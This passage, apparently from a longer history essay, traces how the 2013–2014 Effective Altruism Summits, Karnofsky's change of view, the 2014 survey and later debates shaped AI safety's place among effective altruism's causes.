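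Beckstead defended his position the same month in MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. A strict person-affecting view, which gives no weight to extra people, implies that extinction hardly matters except for its effect on those already alive. He found this very hard to believe. A moderate view gives extra people some weight but less than others, which causes a problem in an everyday case. Suppose a health programme could protect some toddlers now or, in a few years, a larger number who have not yet been born. The moderate view can favour the first group simply because they already exist.

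He also denied that his view obliges people to have children. He argued that extra happy lives can be good without anyone having a duty to create them, because raising a child is a heavy burden on parents who do not want one, and donating money or time probably does more good. This addresses the charge that his view is too demanding, but not Mannino's doubt that failing to create a happy person was a moral problem at all.

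In the LessWrong comments, Beckstead gave a different reply, arguing that even people who care only about preventing suffering should focus on the far future, because nearly all possible suffering lies there too. Mannino agreed and said he found that general conclusion obvious, but he disputed which future to aim for. He argued that an enormous population would probably include an enormous number of miserable lives, and he took seriously the idea that no number of happy lives could make up for one of them. Another commenter suggested that a friendly superintelligent AI could guarantee everyone a decent life. Mannino answered that nobody could be sure such an AI would exist or be friendly.

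Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, had estimated that future happiness would exceed future suffering by a factor of between 2 and 50, if one traded them off as most people do. He thought this trade-off was badly wrong, because it accepted a minute of medieval torture in return for a few days or weeks of good life. By his own standard, the future was almost certain to be bad on balance. For someone with that view, preventing extinction could do harm. Equal concern for future people therefore justifies putting existential risk ahead of poverty only if one also judges that the future will be good and that more good lives make it better.

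### Karnofsky's answer in July 2014

A month before the second Summit, Karnofsky explained his position in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014). He accepted that people may do most of their good through their effects on future generations. Without that belief, he wrote, he would probably have favoured helping the global poor over funding science or reducing catastrophic risks, and would have been much more interested in animal welfare. He found no obvious flaw in Bostrom's argument but gave it only limited weight, because it relied on speculative predictions about a distant future.

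He then argued that valuing the far future, even enormously, does not settle what to do. People who did something clearly useful in their own time, such as those who developed the steam engine, had changed the future for the better without planning to. He knew of few cases of people achieving as much by acting on theories about the distant future. Work with visible results also teaches people more, because they can see when they are wrong. If nobody can find a reliable way to make a huge difference, he thought, making a small but dependable one might be best even for the far future.

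The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Few people before the twentieth century tried to prevent human extinction, so their lack of success is little evidence about whether it can be done. Historians also remember inventions that changed the world more readily than the many useful acts that had no lasting effect. The point about learning is stronger, because a charity can count the bed nets it delivers, while nobody can observe an extinction that was prevented.

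Karnofsky called global catastrophic risks a promising area for philanthropists. He did not tell everyone to fund bed nets, and he encouraged people with a deep understanding of ambitious, risky projects to pursue those projects. In January he had told Yudkowsky that existential risk received too little funding, and that he would start funding work on it even with a smaller budget than that of Good Ventures, GiveWell's partner foundation. He objected to declaring existential risk the most important cause on the evidence then available.

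In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler way to help the future, saving money for later people to spend. At 2% interest, $1,000 grows to about $1 million in 350 years. Karnofsky doubted that he could write instructions that would still direct the money well a century later, and argued that the benefits of a bed net also compound as a healthy child grows up. Jacy Anthis thought that campaigns against factory farming might do at least as much for the future as fighting poverty, by changing people's values. Karnofsky expected empowering humans to do more. Tomasik challenged the assumption behind that answer, that faster progress generally makes the far future better. He said this was much more controversial among effective altruists than the idea that progress would improve the next few decades, and Karnofsky agreed.

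## Did the summits help bring AI safety into effective altruism?

The summits probably helped make AI risk one of effective altruism's recognised causes, but the people who later moved money towards it gave other reasons for doing so. The best evidence of the summits' influence is the essay Muehlhauser published a week after the 2013 summit.

### A list of four causes

In *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*, Muehlhauser started from the groups he had just seen together in Oakland and divided the movement's work into four areas. He listed them roughly in order of size and visibility.

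| Area | Aim | Organisations he named |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Poverty reduction | Better incomes, health and education for poor people | GiveWell, Good Ventures, The Life You Can Save, Giving What We Can |
| 2. Meta effective altruism | Spreading the movement's ideas, making its members more effective and studying which causes to choose | 80,000 Hours, CFAR, Leverage Research |
| 3. The far future | Securing a good future for the vast number of people who could live in it, for example by reducing existential risk | Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI |
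| 4. Animal suffering | Reducing the suffering of animals cost-effectively | Effective Animal Activism |

AI came under the far future, through MIRI's work on Friendly AI, and did not have its own area. Muehlhauser also noted there that Karnofsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who later became well known for his work on AI alignment, had dissented. They had argued that reducing poverty or building the movement might secure the far future better than working on it directly.

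Muehlhauser left environmentalism off the list because he knew of few effective altruists who had studied the other areas closely and still chosen environmental work. The people and groups he listed had considered all four areas and had tended to influence one another. A cause's place on the list therefore depended partly on contact between its supporters and the rest of the movement, and the Summit had just provided a week of it. He ended by urging effective altruists to "go out of their way" to cooperate, whichever area they preferred, which for someone who gave to malaria charities meant treating Friendly AI researchers as colleagues.

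People kept using the list. Years later, one reader commented that it was an important piece of the movement's history, but had some hesitations about "quite how canonical this has become". Another thought the essay had probably done more good than harm, but that it had made the four areas look like the only ones. This reader had often heard people talk about "the four cause areas of EA", but attributed much of the effect to their own psychology. If this reader was right, being on the list helped the far future as a cause, at the expense of causes that nobody had yet proposed.

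It is harder to show that the Summit produced the list. Muehlhauser already directed MIRI and had argued in June that Friendly AI research was a form of effective altruism. He also called the Future of Humanity Institute the main centre for research on existential risk, although it was not among the organisations he listed as attending. The Summit gave him an occasion to state a view he already held, and an example of the groups working together.

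Landau-Taylor's announcement of the 2014 events included the "more than ever" line about existential risk on LessWrong but not on the EA Forum. The LessWrong version also invited readers to join people who "use rationality to improve the world", while the EA Forum version simply welcomed newcomers. He seems to have tailored the announcement to each audience, so the line is poor evidence that the movement's priorities had changed since 2013.

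### What effective altruists supported in 2014

The movement's first survey opened in May 2014, ten months after the first Summit and less than three months before the second. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed answers from 813 self-described effective altruists. Respondents could support as many causes as they liked. Poverty had 579 supporters (71%), AI risk had 332 (41%) and other existential risks had 301. At least one of AI risk, other existential risks and other far-future concerns had the support of 441 people (54%). MIRI had 77 donors in the sample, more than any other charity except GiveWell's three recommendations. The most popular of those three, the Against Malaria Foundation, had 211.

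These figures probably overstate the support for work on AI risk. The survey's organisers advertised it on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours or The Life You Can Save, and people from LessWrong were more likely to support work on existential risk. Almost a third of the respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong.

Only four people wrote that they had first heard of effective altruism through Leverage. This is weak evidence against the summits' influence, since most attendees must have heard of effective altruism already. Someone who went to Oakland to talk about malaria and became worried about AI there might have appeared in the survey under "personal contact", which 237 people said had got them more involved. Without a survey from before the first summit, nobody can tell how many such people there were.

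Hurford and colleagues also compared their results with Muehlhauser's list, which they thought would lead readers to expect roughly equal support for the four areas. A commenter on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* called this misleading, with good reason, since Muehlhauser had ranked the areas by size and put poverty first. But his list did leave out environmentalism, which had 317 supporters in the survey, slightly more than the 296 for animals.

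*EA Survey cause prioritization* reports that respondents rated global poverty even higher in 2015 than in later years, and that support for several causes concerned with the long-term future has grown since. The EA Forum's history of the movement describes the growth in support for these causes after 2014 as slight. Neither finding suggests that the two summits suddenly persuaded members to prioritize these causes.

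### Other routes in 2013 and 2014

Interest in existential risk was also spreading through the Oxford side of the movement, where Ord had raised the subject with MacAskill in 2009. Later in July 2013, the Centre for Effective Altruism took 60 people from its four charities to a castle in Wales. Morgan, who had just been in Oakland, wrote in The Life You Can Save's *The Centre for Effective Altruism's Weekend Away in Wales* that many people at the Summit had come from technology startups, while many of those in Wales were philosophers.

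The Welsh weekend included a formal debate on whether global poverty, animal welfare or extinction risk was the best cause. The speaker for poverty challenged the others to name a donation as cost-effective and well proven as one to the Against Malaria Foundation. The speaker for animals pointed to the billions in factory farms and the far larger number of nonhuman beings that might exist in future. The speaker for extinction risk relied on the astronomical number of future lives. Morgan did not say who won, or whether anyone brought up AI. The debate shows that extinction was already a serious rival to poverty among people whose organisations had mostly begun with poverty. Ord and MacAskill's account of the movement's Oxford years includes a photograph of a debate at a Welsh castle, probably this one.

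The following month, Beckstead, Singer and Wage wrote about extinction for Singer's much larger audience. They asked readers to imagine that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, about 70,000 years ago, had wiped out humanity. The deaths at the time, they argued, would have been trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since. They also answered the objection that nobody can benefit from being brought into existence. They said most people accept that it would be bad for a child to be born into a short life of constant pain. If existence can harm a person but never benefit them, they argued, having any child would be wrong, because every birth carries some risk of harm and no benefit could offset it.

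The article promoted concern about extinction in general more than about AI. Its list of threats included asteroids, engineered diseases and nuclear war, but it did not name AI, which could only have come under "dangerous future technologies". The three writers also declined to say how extinction ranked against global poverty.

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky and two young scientists from Stanford, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, to discuss AI and MIRI's strategy. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI described the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community, but they disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points. He worried that an AI built to produce smiling faces might fill the universe with them and do nothing for human happiness. Steinhardt and Amodei found that kind of failure implausible. Karnofsky expected people to solve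 many of the hardest safety problems later, with help from better AI tools, while Yudkowsky feared there might be no time left by then. Karnofsky and Amodei also thought it would be fairly easy to rally people behind safety, but Yudkowsky disagreed.

Four months later, Steinhardt took part in GiveWell's interview with Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, Russell thought the risks from AI already needed attention. He said his colleagues neglected them because the subject sounded like science fiction, researchers took warnings as attacks on their field, and most of them were busy with nearer problems. He thought the greatest obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying the risks. He suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two to create one, after which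 government science agencies might pay for the work. This small working meeting of specialists would have been very different from a Summit for donors, students and charity staff.

By August 2015, Steinhardt and Amodei were both scientific advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures. These records show the same few people going from arguing with MIRI to advising a major funder. No known records show a similar path from the talks at either Summit.

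Another event, Good Done Right, took place at All Souls College, Oxford, in July 2014, a few weeks before the second Summit. Giving What We Can called the three-day meeting the first academic conference on effective altruism. Bostrom and Beckstead spoke there, along with Ord, MacAskill and Parfit. Parfit spoke about how to avoid the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happier one. Anyone who argues for protecting the future because it could hold enormous numbers of people has to deal with that problem.

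### What changed a funder's mind

Karnofsky's case is the best test of the summits' influence, because he spoke at the first one, doubted MIRI's argument and later directed large grants to AI safety. He explained the change in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

He had first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007. They interested him, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed them, so he assumed the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to explain. His best guess was that future AI would work as a tool that offers answers for people to use or ignore, rather than as an agent that pursues goals by itself. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. GiveWell began a brief investigation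 in January 2014, and by June he suspected that the field was neglecting a real problem.

Karnofsky called the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it the "most dramatic update". He had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a problem in giving machines the right values, the published criticisms seemed weak, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher make his argument about tools. Open Philanthropy also named a safety conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early 2015 among the things that changed his view.

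In the same period, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to donors as the most detailed argument for one particular danger, though GiveWell did not endorse everything in the book. GiveWell had paused its own investigation when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference, and resumed it after attending.

Karnofsky does not mention either Summit when he explains his new views on AI and on effective altruists. This fits his aim of finding out whether AI experts had a good answer to MIRI, which he could not have learned from a week among altruists, many of whom had come to effective altruism through LessWrong.

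There is one indirect link. Karnofsky wrote that he had come to respect effective altruists partly because MIRI's staff did not rest their case on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and he said that a January 2014 conversation with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had helped persuade him. In that conversation, Yudkowsky drew on what he had heard from Karnofsky at the Summit, so the Summit contributed some material to a discussion that helped change a funder's view of the people behind the AI argument. But the two men had also met in October and might well have had the discussion anyway.

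Other accounts give the summits only general credit. The EA Forum's history says that *Superintelligence* made many effective altruists more interested in AI safety, and that Beckstead's thesis did the same for the long-term future. It lists the 2013 Summit but doesn't credit it with a similar effect. In the comments on *When Did EA Start?*, a 2023 post, one person called the early summits "pretty important". A reply said that even the first summit came too late to explain how the movement began, though it might have helped the movement grow.

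In *EA Global 2018 Beckstead fireside chat*, Beckstead (2018) responded to the suggestion that effective altruists had moved towards existential risk since 2012 without many new arguments, having simply become more confident or more willing to take an unconventional position. Beckstead thought some things had changed, but that the movement should mostly have acted more boldly and sooner. If effective altruists had lacked confidence, meeting dozens of like-minded people at the summits may have mattered more than any lecture. A successful book or a supportive professor could also have given them confidence, and Karnofsky's account favours those explanations.

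### Matthews and the place of AI at EA Global

By 2015, AI had become much more prominent in the series of events that began in Oakland. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, attended that summer's EA Global at Google's offices in Mountain View, where Bostrom, Russell and Elon Musk were on the main panel. NextBillion reposted the opening of his article as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The original headline also mentioned that he came away worried. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply to Matthews, quotes the passage where he wrote that effective altruism had begun by mostly fighting global poverty and was turning into a way to fund computer science.

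That history fits GiveWell and Giving What We Can better than it fits the summits. A commenter on *When Did EA Start?* cited the 2013 Summit as evidence that the long-term future had been a major theme from early on. Another commenter replied that critics objected to the theme's growing dominance rather than its presence. Both points are consistent with what is known of the Oakland programme, where MIRI was one of eight groups that introduced themselves.

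Matthews also criticized the reasoning he heard at the conference. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reproduces an excerpt in which Matthews says attendees told him that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk outweighed global poverty, because 10^52 people might live in the future. Matthews replied that nobody could know whether a $1,000 donation to MIRI cut the risk by something like 10^-17 or 10^-66. The donation would save 10^35 expected lives in the first case and far less than one in the second.

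The blogger Scott Alexander answered him in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). He imagined an AI researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous machine when a tornado catches him, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up, just as a presidential election ends in a tie and he wins the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander put the probability of all this at about 10^-65. Anyone who put the chance that a donation would help at 10^-66 would have to believe that this was ten times less likely than all those events happening together.

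Alexander was right that people cannot add zeros until a calculation gives the answer they want. But he did not consider that a donation might make things worse, for instance by drawing talented people into building AI. If the chances of harm and help are close, they nearly cancel out, and multiplying the small difference by 10^52 gives an enormous number that could be positive or negative. Ryan Carey made the more useful point in *A response to Matthews on AI risk* that the case for AI safety never needed tiny probabilities. The median AI researcher at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by some date between 2035 and 2050.

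Matthews later changed his mind, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that he had plainly been wrong to dismiss the subject. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, financial institutions and insurers would be responding to it. Karnofsky had once drawn much the same conclusion from the experts' silence. Matthews now works for the organization formerly called Open Philanthropy, so he is no longer an outside critic.

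He wrote that he had been wrong not to be open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and transform society, as the people he had met in 2015 were. He did not count it as a mistake that he had failed to adopt a particular view of AI's dangers or its place among other causes, since those people disagreed about both.

Even if AI safety advocates were right about AI's progress, their work was the best use of a donation only if it reduced the danger and did more good than the same money could have done elsewhere. Readers of the EA Forum copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* argued about this. One saw no strong evidence that the safety movement had lowered the risk, and thought AI companies would have done much of the research anyway because customers want reliable products. Another credited effective altruists with helping to staff government safety institutes and independent testing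 organisations. A third said early safety advocates might have made the race to build AI start sooner and run faster.

The comparison with malaria nets also depends on how soon a catastrophe might come. One commenter pointed out that the usual estimate of a net's benefits assumes the child lives a full life, with 40 years of higher income. The nets would do much less good if AI killed everyone within a few years, but could still be an excellent purchase if that did not happen. Another commenter expected the early interest in AI to eventually help the poor. Anthropic's seven co-founders, most of whom had been closely involved with effective altruists or the LessWrong community, have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity. The commenter valued the pledges at about $37.8 billion and expected much of the money to go to causes other than AI, though the pledges' value depends on the company's continued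 success.
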